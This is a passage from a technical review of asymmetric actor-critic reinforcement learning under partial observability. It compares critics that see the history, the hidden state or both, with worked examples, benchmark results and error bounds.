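When $p$ is below 0.25, the error reinforces itself. Training makes questions rarer, which lowers $v$, which makes asking look even worse. The assistant ends up always guessing and gets a reward of 0.5 per conversation, when it could have got 0.9. When $p$ is above 0.25, the assistant learns to ask, but more slowly than it should. At $p = 0.5$, the average push towards asking is 0.025, a quarter of the correct 0.1.

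The temporal-difference error for asking a question is $-0.1 + v - v = -0.1$, whatever the value of $p$. The training signal therefore includes the penalty for asking but not the benefit. A critic that learns action values in the same way also learns a value of $0.4 + 0.4p$ for asking.

Training the critic on full returns changes the numbers but doesn't solve the problem. The critic then predicts the average return over all the decisions, $(0.5 + 1.4p)/(1 + p)$, which is 0.8 at $p = 0.5$. If the procedure still bootstraps from this prediction when it updates the assistant, the threshold falls from 0.25 to 0.125. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) explain why the two ways of training a critic disagree in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*. One-step bootstrapping assumes the critic's input contains everything that matters for the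 future, whereas averaging full returns does not. Their value functions see observations but not the state, the reverse of the situation here, but the mechanism is the same.

### Harmless and harmful uses

The same faulty critic doesn't bias the update if the procedure only subtracts its prediction from the full return, because the user's goal meets the condition for a baseline. At $p = 0.5$, the critic predicts 0.7 after an answer and the return is 1, which can make the update noisier. The update is unbiased even if $V(s)$ isn't well-defined.

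In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) made the same distinction for fully observed problems. An inaccurate critic biases their weighted sum of temporal-difference errors unless $\lambda = 1$. They consider bias worse than noise because an algorithm with a biased gradient can settle on a poor solution even with unlimited data.

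Summaries of this research often leave out the distinction. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) and *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, 2026) both describe state-only critics as giving biased gradients, without an exception for baselines. The proofs cover narrower cases. Baisero and Amato treat $V(s)$ as an estimate of $V(h)$ and analyse an algorithm that bootstraps after every step. Lyu and colleagues study methods that use the critic's action values in place of returns. Errors in individual values might cancel out, so they also prove separately that the bias can reach the gradient.

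When $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, the harm depends on how long the information takes to improve the reward. With the critic from the table, the estimated advantage of asking is $-0.1 + \lambda(1 - v)$. For an assistant that almost never asks, $v$ is about 0.5 and the estimated advantage of guessing is about 0, so training favours asking once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.2. A $\lambda$ of 0.95 is well above this threshold, so this assistant would learn to ask.

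But here the reward comes one step after the assistant asks for the answer. If it came 50 steps later, with no other rewards or changes in the critic's prediction in between, the correction would be multiplied by $0.95^{50}$, or about 0.08. The estimated advantage of asking would then be $-0.1 + 0.08 \times 0.5 = -0.06$, and the assistant would again learn not to ask.

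## Critics that see both the history and the hidden information

The assistant in the last example stopped asking questions because its critic couldn't distinguish answered questions from unanswered ones. The conversation includes the user's answer, so the obvious fix is to give the critic both the conversation and the user's goal. Baisero and Amato proved that this removes the bias for any task and any agent. Their experiments also raised the harder question of why the hidden state should help the critic at all.

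### A value for each history and state

A history-state critic estimates the expected return given both inputs:

$$V(h, s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid h_t = h,\ s_t = s].$$

The history determines how the agent will behave, and the state determines how the world will respond. The value of a history and state together is always well-defined, because the length of the history fixes the time step. This value can also differ between visits to the fork in Heaven-Hell with and without the priest's information, whereas a state-only critic has to give both visits the same value.

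Theorem 5.1 states that these values average to the correct history value over the agent's belief. The proof is one line:

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid h] = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\big[\mathbb{E}[G_t \mid h, s]\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\big[V(h, s)\big].$$

The middle step writes an average as a sum of the averages for each possible state, weighted by the state's probability. This step fails for a state-only critic, because its value for $s$ also averages over other histories.

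The same argument gives $Q(h, a) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}[Q(h, s, a)]$ for action values, and the asymmetric policy gradient (Theorem 5.2) follows. At each step,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{h,a}\big[Q(h, a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid h)\big] &= \mathbb{E}_{h,a}\big[\mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}[Q(h, s, a)]\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid h)\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{h,s,a}\big[Q(h, s, a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid h)\big].
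\end{aligned}
$$

The second line relies on two facts. The term $\nabla \log \pi(a \mid h)$ doesn't depend on the state, so it can move inside the inner average. And the agent chooses its action from the history alone, so learning which action it chose doesn't change the probabilities of the states. Adding up the steps, with a factor $\gamma^t$ for discounting, gives the full gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, Q(h_t, s_t, a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

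Baisero and Amato's algorithm bootstraps from the new critic after every step, so its temporal-difference error $\delta_t$ is the usual one with $\hat V(h, s)$ in place of $\hat V(h)$. If the critic is accurate, the average of $\delta_t$ for a given history and action equals the advantage. A partly trained critic still causes bias, whatever its inputs.

In the ask-or-guess example, the history-state critic predicts 1 after the user's answer, whichever goal the user has. The estimated value of asking is therefore −0.1 + 1 = 0.9, which is correct. The estimate is correct no matter how rarely the assistant asks, so an assistant that starts out asking less than a quarter of the time no longer gets stuck.

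Take again the assistant that asks 50% of the time, delivers A 40% of the time and delivers B 10% of the time. For the opening message, the critic predicts 0.85 if the user wants A and 0.55 if the user wants B. The temporal-difference errors are:

| Action | User wants A | User wants B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | +0.05 | +0.35 | +0.20 |
| Deliver A | +0.15 | −0.55 | −0.20 |
| Deliver B | −0.85 | +0.45 | −0.20 |

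When the user wants A, the error for delivering A is larger than the error for asking, so an assistant that could see the goal should learn to deliver A. This assistant can't see the goal, so delivering A in response to the same opening message also receives the error of −0.55 from users who want B. Averaged over both groups of users, the errors equal the correct advantages, and the assistant learns to ask.

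### Eight tasks that need memory

Baisero and Amato compared critics on eight navigation tasks in which the agent has to find something out and remember it: two sizes each of Heaven-Hell, Shopping and Memory-Four-Rooms, plus Car-Flag and Cleaner. Shopping is the closest to the assistant's situation, because the agent can ask for information in exchange for a penalty. It has to buy an item at an unknown place in a grid. The reward is −1 for each move, −2 for asking where the item is, −5 for trying to buy it in the wrong place, and +10 for buying it.

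Baisero and Amato trained five variants of one algorithm. Three had agents with full memory and differed only in the critic, which received the history, the state or both. The other two used only the latest two or four actions and observations, to check that the tasks need a longer memory. For each variant and task, they tried 45 combinations of learning rates and exploration settings, with 20 runs of each, for a total of 36,000 runs. They reported the best combination, so poor tuning is an unlikely explanation for the failures.

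| Task | What the agent must learn or remember | History critic | State-only critic | History-state critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven-Hell (both sizes) | Which exit leads to heaven | Failed | Failed | Solved |
| Shopping (both sizes) | Where the item is | Slower or less successful | Slow, settled on a worse policy | Best |
| Car-Flag | Which end of a track has the good flag | Failed | Solved | Solved |
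| Cleaner | Which parts of a maze are clean | Learned | Learned, then collapsed | Learned |
| Memory-Four-Rooms (both sizes) | The colour that marks the good exit | Learned | Failed | Learned |

The two short-memory variants did poorly on most tasks. The history-state critic was the best or among the best on every task, and only its agent learned Heaven-Hell.

Car-Flag resembles Heaven-Hell, with a third flag on the track that shows which end is good, but the state-only critic still worked there. This may be because a car on a straight track passes the third flag by accident often enough. A state-only critic can therefore sometimes work on a task that requires gathering information. All the variants also bootstrapped after every step, which is when the state-only critic's bias does the most harm, so the comparison doesn't show how well that critic would work with $\lambda$ close to 1.

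Baisero and Amato tracked the critics' predictions for four situations in the larger Heaven-Hell to see what the critics had learned. The agent is at the fork in all four. The situations differ in whether heaven is on the left or the right and whether the agent has visited the priest.

- **The history critic** gave identical predictions for the two situations without a visit, because the agent has observed the same things in both.
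- **The state-only critic** gave identical predictions with and without a visit, for each position of heaven.
- **The history-state critic** could give four different predictions. It predicted a higher return when the agent had visited the priest, which is the difference that makes the detour worth learning.

Because the agent and critic learn together, we can't tell from these curves whether good predictions led to good behaviour or the other way round. The history critic's failure is also puzzling, because its input distinguishes an agent that has visited the priest from one that hasn't, so it could have learned that the visit is valuable.

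### Why should the state help?

The policy gradient needs only the value of the history, and a history critic can in principle learn that value exactly. Baisero and Amato consider two explanations for why adding the state helps anyway.

They call one of them **state as information**. It holds that the critic's values are more informative because the state gives the critic information that the history doesn't. They reject this for two reasons. First, the gradient requires $V(h)$, so no other value can be more correct. Second, the theorem would still hold if the critic received a state drawn at random from the agent's belief instead of the true state. The random state would give no new information about the world, but the critic's values would have the same mean and variance.

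They prefer an explanation called **state as a feature**. A history critic has to turn a long sequence of observations into a useful summary before it can predict anything, which is hard. The belief would be an excellent summary, and a state drawn from the belief is a noisy version of that summary. On this view, the true state helps because it is a convenient hint about what the history means, and they conjecture that a substitute state would work equally well.

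Lyu and colleagues support part of this. They extended their result about centralised critics to the hidden state, showing that if exact action values replace the return, adding the state to the critic never reduces the gradient's noise and often increases it. Yet in their experiments with teams of agents, the history-state critic was often the best choice, and in a predator-and-prey task it beat critics that had only the history or only the state. Since this critic would have no advantage if its values were exact, they attribute its success to smaller errors in its learned values.

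The argument about substitute states is too strong, however, because it treats $V(h, s)$ only as an estimate of $V(h)$. Training also compares the critic's prediction with actual returns, which depend on the true state. For the assistant above, a baseline that used the true goal lowered the variance of the gradient contributions from 0.031 to 0.026, because the true goal explains some of the luck in a guess. If the critic instead chose between the same two predictions, 0.85 and 0.55, using a goal drawn at random, it would only add noise, and the variance would rise to 0.037.

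The true state can also make the critic's own training data less noisy. Ebi and colleagues point out that returns vary less, on average, once the hidden information is known. For the assistant's opening message, the variance of the return is 0.165 without the goal and 0.143 with it. A substitute goal would have no such effect. Ebi and colleagues add that less noise doesn't guarantee an easier prediction problem, since the critic also has more cases to learn. (Lambrechts and colleagues turn the advantage of seeing the state into an error bound.)

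Training a critic on substitute states could settle the matter, but Baisero and Amato did not do this in any of their five variants. The belief is easy to compute exactly in the larger Heaven-Hell, which has only 36 states.

Some of Ebi and colleagues' experiments come close to a test from the other direction, because they gave the critic facts that the agent could already work out from its history, so those facts served purely as features. In Car-Flag, the agent doesn't observe the car's speed but can calculate it from successive positions. The agent learned faster and earned higher returns when the critic received the speed along with the history than with any of the critics from the 2022 study, including the one with the full state. In a pole-balancing task where the agent sees only positions and angles, the average final score was 0.06 with a history critic and 0.58 when the critic also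 received the pole's rotation speed.

Giving the critic a feature of the history doesn't always help, though. In a memory game called Repeat First, the agent sees a card and must keep naming its suit while other cards go by. Telling the critic the suit lowered the average final score from 0.83 to 0.35, although scores varied widely between runs. This may be because the agent and critic shared a memory in this experiment. A critic that is told the suit doesn't need the memory to retain it, so training the critic no longer helps the agent remember it.

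The feature explanation therefore accounts for some large gains, but the evidence doesn't support Baisero and Amato's stronger claim that it doesn't matter whether the state is the true one.

### Reusing the agent's memory

If summarising the history is the hard part, the critic might borrow a summary that already exists. An agent with a neural network for a memory compresses its history into a list of numbers $z$ and chooses its actions from $z$ alone. Louette and colleagues proved that a critic with the state and this memory has the same values as one with the state and the whole history:

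$$V(s, z) = V(s, h).$$

The proof follows the episode forward. The memory determines the probabilities of the next action. The state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state, which determines the probabilities of the next observation. The old memory, the action and the observation then determine the new memory. The rest of the history isn't used in any of these steps, so it can't affect the expected return. The critic needs the state as well as the memory because the memory may have lost facts about the world that still affect future rewards.

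They tested the idea in a simulated chase in which a drone with a camera has ten seconds to get within 20 cm of another drone. The critic's hidden information included the exact motion of both drones and which of four flight patterns the other drone was following. Over 20 runs per critic, the one that used the agent's memory learned faster than the history-state critic, which had to learn its own summary of the history. In an open arena, the history-state critic also levelled off at a lower return and varied much more between runs. A sound critic can therefore perform poorly in practice if its input is hard to learn from.

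The state-only critic did about as well as the memory-based critic in the open arena and slightly worse when a wall could hide the other drone. Louette and colleagues attribute this to the state leaving out little when the target is usually in view. They also trained with $\lambda = 0.95$, which would have reduced the state-only critic's bias.

A fourth critic received the state, the current camera image and the previous action, and its agents failed to learn in either arena. Louette and colleagues take this as confirmation that the critic needs memory, but the state-only critic succeeded without memory and with strictly less input. The failure is better evidence that extra input can harm learning.

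### Choosing what the critic should see

Full access to the state is not always available, and the proof doesn't require it. Ebi and colleagues, in work presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, replace the state with any signal $i$ whose probabilities depend on the current state. The signal could be one sensor reading, a noisy hint, or even the action that an expert with full information would take. The value becomes $V(h, i) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid h, i]$, and splitting the average as before gives

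$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{i \mid h}\big[V(h, i)\big].$$

They conclude in Theorem 3.1 that the policy gradient is unbiased for every such signal. Giving the critic an expert's action doesn't push the agent to copy the expert, because the critic uses the action only to predict the return.

Partial signals complicate bootstrapping. Suppose a signal reveals the user's goal on one turn and nothing on the next. On the first turn, the critic bootstraps from a next-turn prediction that no longer takes the goal into account, so its value for that goal can be wrong. Ebi and colleagues treat the one-step recursion for $V(h, i)$ as always exact, but it isn't in such cases. Their conclusion still holds because the errors cancel when averaged over the signals possible for a given history, though they would not cancel if the critic lacked the history.

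Since every signal is sound, the engineer has to decide which ones are useful. Ebi and colleagues propose two statistical tests. One needs no trained agent or critic:

1. Run any policy, even a random one, and record the histories, actions, returns and candidate signal.
2. Train one model to predict the return from the history and action, and another to predict the signal from the same inputs.
3. Subtract the predictions, which leaves the parts of the return and the signal that the history and action don't explain.
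4. Measure how strongly these leftovers depend on each other, and compare the result with what remains after shuffling the return leftovers between episodes. If shuffled data rarely show as strong a link, the signal counts as informative.

The other test is done after training. It checks whether a critic trained with the signal has lower squared prediction error on new episodes than a critic trained without it.

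Ebi and colleagues tried both tests on a randomly generated problem with 20 states, each described by five numbers. The agent saw the first two numbers, while the reward depended almost entirely on the fourth and fifth. The table gives the average p-value from each test over ten runs, where a small value is evidence that the signal helps. The last column is the sum of the agent's average returns during training.

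| Signal for the critic | Test before training | Test after training | Total return (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 106 |
| Numbers 1 and 2, which the agent sees | 0.44 | 0.80 | 107 |
| Numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 107 |
| Numbers 1, 2, 3 and 5 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 111 |
| Numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 123 |
| All five (full state) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 119 |

The signal with the two numbers that matter did best in both tests and led to the highest return. However, its lead over the full state was small compared with the variation between runs, where returns typically differed by about 18,000. The tests also did not perfectly predict how much a signal would help the agent learn. The signal with numbers 1 to 4 looked useful in the test after training, but the agent gained almost nothing from it.

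The test before training can also miss useful signals. It checks for information beyond the history, so nothing should remain in step 3 for a fact that the history already implies. An accurate version of the test would therefore reject the car's speed in Car-Flag, even though speed turned out to be an excellent signal. The test after training could detect the speed's value because it measures whether the critic predicts better.

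On standard benchmarks, Ebi and colleagues chose the signals by hand and ran each critic 20 times. They used six of the navigation tasks from the 2022 study:

- **Car-Flag and both sizes of Memory-Four-Rooms:** the partial signal beat the full state. In Memory-Four-Rooms it was a slightly wider view of the agent's surroundings.
- **Shopping:** the distance to the item led to faster learning than the full state and a similar final return.
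- **Heaven-Hell and Cleaner:** the full state was slightly better.

Partial signals can also add less training time than the full state. In the smaller Memory-Four-Rooms, the full state added 58% to the training time of a history critic, and the partial signal added 6%. In research on teams of agents, critics with hand-picked relevant features have sometimes performed best, according to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*.

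Results were more mixed on six further tasks from POPGym, a collection of memory problems. Ebi and colleagues tried three to five partial signals on each task and plotted only the best, which favours partial signals. Their full results include cases where hidden information didn't help. In a card-counting task, the history critic averaged 0.85 and the critic with the full state 0.75. The only signal that beat the history critic was an expert's answer, at 0.88. In a card-matching game, the full state scored highest, at 0.42 against 0.26 for the best partial signal, but its results varied so much between runs that the ranking is uncertain.

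## Why hidden information can speed up learning

A history critic and a history-state critic give the same average gradient once they are accurate, so hidden information has to help by making the critic more accurate during training. In *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Lambrechts and colleagues prove that hidden information removes one source of error, the agent's imperfect memory. However, another group found that the standard algorithm can need an impractical number of episodes even when its critic sees the full state.

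### A memory that is good enough to act on

The history gets longer with every step, so a practical agent works from a summary of it, which Lambrechts and colleagues call the **agent state** $z$. After each action and observation, a rule $U$ produces the next one:

$$z_{t+1} \sim U(\cdot \mid z_t, a_t, o_{t+1}).$$

The agent then draws its action from $\pi(a \mid z)$. The last few observations or the exact belief can serve as an agent state.

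Most summaries of an agent's history lose information. An agent state is aliased when histories that imply different beliefs about the world can lead to that same state. A symmetric critic uses the same memory as the agent, so both lack the information about the world that the memory has lost. This differs from the problem with the state-only critic, which lacked information that the agent had.

In a small example from Lambrechts and colleagues, an agent starts, with equal probability, at the left door, the right door, or inside one of the two rooms behind them. The left room holds a treasure and the right one a tiger. At a door, the agent can enter or swap to the other door. The doors have labels, but both rooms are completely dark, and an agent that enters one stays there for good. It earns 1 per step in the treasure room and nothing anywhere else.

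The agent state is just the latest observation: Left, Right or Dark. The agent needs no more than this, since the best policy is to enter at Left and swap at Right. A critic with the same memory runs into trouble, though. Suppose the current policy always enters, and the discount factor is 0.9:

| Agent state | True value | Symmetric critic with one-step bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 9 | 4.5 |
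| Right | 0 | 4.5 |
| Dark | 5 | 5 |

The value of 5 for Dark is correct because it is the average of 10 for the treasure room and 0 for the tiger room. But both doors lead to Dark, so the critic's target for each door is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

This error would mislead the agent. If it tries swapping at the right-hand door, the critic estimates 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 for the swap and 4.5 for entering, so training favours entering the tiger's room. The true values are 8.1 for swapping and 0 for entering. A critic that also sees which room the agent is in predicts 10 for one room and 0 for the other, so it values both doors correctly. A critic that learns from full returns would also value them correctly, without any hidden information.

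### Two bounds that differ by one term

Lambrechts and colleagues compare the two critics in general by deriving an upper bound on each one's error after a finite amount of training. Both critics are linear, so they predict action values with a weighted sum of fixed features. The symmetric critic's features depend on the agent state and the action, while the asymmetric critic's also depend on the hidden state. This makes the asymmetric critic a simple version of the memory-based critic that Louette and colleagues later tested in their drone chase. Each critic makes $K$ updates, collects $m$ actual rewards before it bootstraps, and keeps the length of its weight vector below a limit $B$.

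Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed $G_{\max} = 1/(1-\gamma)$. The bound on the root-mean-square error is a sum of these terms:

| Source of error | Size | Symmetric critic | Critic with hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | $\sqrt{\dfrac{(G_{\max} + 2B)^2 + 4B^2}{2(1-\gamma^m)\sqrt{K}}}$ | Yes | Yes |
| Approximation | $\dfrac{1+\gamma^m}{1-\gamma^m}$ × error of the best possible weights | Yes | Yes |
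| Distribution shift | $(G_{\max} + B)\sqrt{\dfrac{2\gamma^m}{1-\gamma^m}\sqrt{\lVert d_m - d\rVert_{\text{TV}}}}$ | Yes | Yes |
| Aliasing | $\varepsilon_{\text{alias}}$, below | Yes | No |

The learning error shrinks with $K^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many updates. The approximation error remains if no weighted sum of the features fits the true values. Distribution shift arises because the critic trains on situations from one distribution, $d$, but bootstraps from situations $m$ steps later, which have a different distribution, $d_m$. The subscript TV stands for total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

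The aliasing term is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{alias}} = \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\Big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^{km}\, \lVert \hat b_{km} - b_{km} \rVert_{\text{TV}} \,\Big|\, z_0 = \cdot\,\Big] \Big\rVert_d .$$

Here $b$ is the belief given the full history and $\hat b$ is the belief given only the agent state. The term adds up the gaps between them at every step where the critic bootstraps, and the outer norm averages over the situations in training. The term doesn't contain $K$, so more training doesn't reduce it. Collecting more rewards before bootstrapping reduces it, because $\gamma^{km}$ falls as $m$ grows.

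The term disappears for the critic that sees the hidden state, because the hidden state and the agent state together determine the probabilities of everything that happens next. That critic's bootstrapping target is therefore correct on average, no matter how much of the history the agent state leaves out.

The three shared terms can differ in size between the two critics. The critic with the hidden state has to fit a function with more inputs, so its approximation error can be larger. Its distribution shift is at least as large for the same $B$ and $m$, since two joint distributions over hidden states and agent states differ at least as much as their marginals over agent states.

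### From the critic to the agent

The full algorithm uses the natural policy gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient so that the update depends less on how the engineer has parametrised the policy. Over $T$ policy updates, the best policy found satisfies

$$
\begin{aligned}
(1-\gamma)\min_{t<T}\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big] \le{}& \varepsilon_{\text{nac}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{inf}} \\
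&+ \bar C_\infty \Big(\varepsilon_{\text{actor}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{grad}} + 2\sqrt{6}\,\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_{t<T}\varepsilon_{\text{critic}}^{\pi_t}\Big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The comparison policy $\pi^*$ is the best policy that uses the same agent state. A privileged critic can't restore information that the agent state no longer contains when the agent acts.

Giving the critic hidden information removes error in two places. The critic's error, averaged over all the policies in training, no longer includes aliasing. The inference term $\varepsilon_{\text{inf}}$ also vanishes. For the symmetric critic, this term is the discounted sum of the belief gaps $\lVert \hat b_k - b_k \rVert_{\text{TV}}$ that would arise under the best policy. The terms $\varepsilon_{\text{nac}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{actor}}$ are the same for both critics, and they shrink with more policy updates and more steps to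 estimate each gradient.

The drawback of a privileged critic is that it can add to $\varepsilon_{\text{grad}}$, the error in the regression that the algorithm uses to find the natural gradient. The regression fits a direction $w$ so that $\langle \nabla \log \pi(a \mid z), w \rangle$ matches the advantage of each action. This inner product can't vary with the hidden state, so some error always remains if the critic's advantage does.

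For the opening message of the assistant that can guess or ask, the advantage of delivering A is +0.15 if the user wants A and −0.55 if the user wants B, but the regression can match only the average, −0.20. Over all three actions, the root-mean-square residual is 0.32, compared with zero for a symmetric critic. This residual doesn't mean that the update points the wrong way, because the average is the correct advantage, and Lambrechts and colleagues prove that both regressions have the natural gradient as a solution. But the residual is still a term in the bound, so the total bound can be larger with hidden information than without it.

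### What the comparison assumes

These are upper bounds on the error, so a smaller bound doesn't prove a smaller error. The bounds can also be loose. In the tiger example, the symmetric critic is off by 4.5 at each door, and an intermediate lemma gives a bound of exactly 4.5. The final theorem multiplies this by 20 to cover the rest of the analysis, which makes 90, although no return in the example can exceed 10. The bounds identify a source of error, but they don't show how much time hidden information would save.

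The theorem also makes the strong assumption that the concentrability coefficient $\bar C_\infty$ is finite. This coefficient measures how much more often, in the worst case, the best policy reaches a situation and takes an action there than the policies in training do. If the best assistant always asks and the one in training asks 1% of the time, the coefficient is at least 100, and it multiplies most of the errors. It is finite only if the agent in training sometimes reaches every situation the best policy reaches and tries the actions the best policy takes there.

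The analysis also assumes a fixed rule for updating the agent state, whereas a neural network learns what to remember. Lambrechts and colleagues argue that the analysis is still informative because a network's memory can be aliased throughout training, especially at the start. This fits the idea of the state as a feature, and it may explain why the history critic failed in Heaven-Hell, since an untrained memory may not retain the priest's information.

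If the agent state kept everything relevant, the aliasing and inference terms would both be zero for the symmetric critic too. Hidden information could still help by making the critic's training data less noisy, but these bounds don't cover that effect. Ebi and colleagues expect this benefit mainly under "value aliasing", where states that lead to different returns share the same full history.

There is still no theory for learned memories. In *Reinformed Dreamer*, Lambrechts and colleagues note that work on recurrent networks has so far produced several hypotheses, and that the existing finite-time results assume a critic with access to the full state.

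### How far an aliased critic can lead training astray

Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, calculated exactly where training ends up in a simple control problem, which an upper bound on the damage doesn't show. An agent tries to keep a quantity $v$ near zero while a hidden, slowly changing force pushes $v$ around. The agent is penalized for both deviations and effort. It sees only $v$ and pushes back in proportion to it, so a single number, the gain, determines its policy.

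The best gain, 1.65, gives a cost 10.4% above that of the best possible controller. But with a symmetric critic and one-step bootstrapping, the average update raises the gain until it reaches 24.8, where the cost is 35% higher than at the best gain. This happens even though the critic's formula can represent the true values exactly, because the hidden force keeps replacing the deviation that the agent's pushes remove. A critic that sees only $v$ therefore greatly overestimates how long deviations last, and its estimate of how sharply costs curve upwards is 15 times too high. As a result, the agent learns to push too hard. With a critic that sees the full state, the average update settles at the best gain.

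In all six simulated runs that began at the best gain, the agent moved away from it, reaching a gain of about 4.8 after 1.2 million steps. Gözel doesn't prove that such runs would eventually reach 24.8.

Raising $\lambda$ to bootstrap later also solves the problem. A $\lambda$ of 0.95 was enough for the assistant that almost never asks, but it changes little here, and nearly all of the improvement comes between 0.98 and 0.99. The value needed depends on how long the hidden force persists, so no single $\lambda$ is safe for every task.

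Experiments with neural networks followed the same pattern. Agents that received the last 32 observations did no better than agents that received only the latest one, although 32 observations contain enough information to estimate the hidden force. At $\lambda = 0.9$ both did badly, and at 0.99 both came close to the best memoryless policy. A network can therefore have the relevant history in its input and still act as if it saw only the latest observation. All these runs used one problem family and one algorithm, so they don't show that memory is generally useless.

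*Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) reports a much larger effect in a task where thrusters can fail. In one test condition, a memoryless agent scored 4.8% with an ordinary critic and 66.4% with a critic that saw the true faults. The best agent with a recurrent memory but no hidden information scored 4.0%. Combining a small recurrent memory with the privileged critic added only three to four points. An aliased critic would explain these results, but the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of removing aliasing from other benefits of knowing the faults, such as less noisy training data.

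### Episodes and computing time

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, ask how many episodes an algorithm needs to get close to the best policy, with exploration included. They study problems whose observations are reasonably informative. Formally, any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$ have to satisfy

$$\lVert \mathbb{O}^\top b - \mathbb{O}^\top b' \rVert_1 \ge \kappa\, \lVert b - b' \rVert_1,$$

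where $\mathbb{O}$ contains the probability of each observation in each state and $\kappa$ is above zero. (They write $\gamma$ for $\kappa$.) A sensor that identifies which of two states is the true one with 85% accuracy has a $\kappa$ of 0.7, and a sensor that is right half the time has a $\kappa$ of 0. In these problems, old observations gradually stop mattering, so the agent can do almost as well with only the last $L$ steps. The required $L$ grows with the logarithm of the number of states and the episode length.

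Even so, computing a good policy is hard. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture, no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for all such problems, even when given a complete description. The fastest possible algorithms take quasi-polynomial time, such as $n^{\log n}$. For $n = 1000$ and logarithms to base 2, that is about $10^{30}$ steps, compared with $10^9$ for $n^3$.

Their Proposition 3.7 turns this fact about computing time into one about episodes:

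1. In each round, the standard asymmetric actor-critic collects some episodes and updates the critic and the policy only for the histories in them. The computing time is therefore polynomial in the number and length of the episodes.
2. If polynomially many episodes were enough, the total computing time would be polynomial as well.
3. Anyone with a description of the problem could then simulate those episodes, hidden states included, and find a near-optimal policy in polynomial time.
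4. The conjecture rules this out, so on some problems the algorithm must need more than polynomially many episodes.

The proof assumes that the critic and policy are stored as tables, and Cai and colleagues note that it still works if the tables cover only recent observations. The argument doesn't depend on what the critic sees, so it would also apply to a symmetric critic that updates the same way. The proof shows that hidden information isn't enough to make the standard algorithm efficient on every problem, but the information may still be useful.

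### Computing more between episodes

An algorithm that uses fewer episodes has to do more computing per episode. Cai and colleagues first use the hidden state to estimate the transition and observation probabilities. For each target state, they train a policy that sees the current state and tries to reach the target. From there they try every action and record what happens. They leave out states that are too hard to reach, because poor estimates for those states could break the property that makes observations informative. They then use the estimated probabilities to compute an approximate belief $\hat b(z)$ for each short memory $z$ of recent actions and observations.

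They then update the policy for all possible memories at once, including those that no episode has visited:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid z) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid z)\, \exp\Big(\eta\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat b(z)}\big[Q(z, s, a)\big]\Big).$$

The critic sees the hidden state, and the update averages its predictions over the belief, whereas the standard algorithm relies on whichever states happened to occur. For the assistant's opening message, the belief assigns each goal a probability of one half, so the average predicted value is 0.5 for either guess and 0.9 for asking. With a step size $\eta$ of 1, a single update raises the probability of asking from 50% to 60%. The critic also adds a bonus to its predictions for actions it has little data on, which encourages exploration.

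With high probability, this algorithm finds a policy that performs within any chosen margin of the best policy that uses the whole history. It needs polynomially many episodes, whereas the best earlier guarantees without hidden information required quasi-polynomially many. Its computing time is still quasi-polynomial, which is unavoidable if the conjecture holds.

The advantage comes from the model being much smaller than the set of possible histories. One of Cai and colleagues' test settings has two states, two actions, two observations and ten steps. By the last step there are more than 500,000 possible histories, but the model's transition and observation tables contain only 120 numbers.

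Cai and colleagues tested their methods only on problems this small. On seven of eight problems whose histories reveal the state, the new method's average reward was 2% to 13% higher than that of the standard asymmetric actor-critic. On the eighth, it was slightly lower. On randomly generated problems without this property, their methods got the highest rewards with few episodes. They acknowledge that the standard methods were designed for much larger problems, and that scaling up their own would take considerable engineering.

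### How both results can hold

Lambrechts and colleagues compare one algorithm with and without hidden information, while Cai and colleagues examine whether the version with hidden information is efficient on every problem in a class. A privileged critic can therefore learn much faster than a symmetric one and still need a huge number of episodes on the hardest problems.

The constants in the actor-critic bound allow for this. Suppose the best policy must choose correctly between two actions 20 times in a row, and the agent starts by choosing at random. It completes the sequence about once in a million episodes, so the concentrability coefficient can be around a million. The limit $B$ on the critic's weights can also be huge. If the critic has a separate weight for every history, $B$ has to grow with the square root of the number of histories, and the number of updates needed for a given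 accuracy grows with the fourth power of $B$. Hidden information removes the aliasing term, but both of these factors remain.

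## Giving a language model's critic the answer

Developers who trained early chat assistants with reinforcement learning mostly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much one update can change the agent. Its critic was usually a copy of the language model with an added output that predicts the return. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, did well without one.

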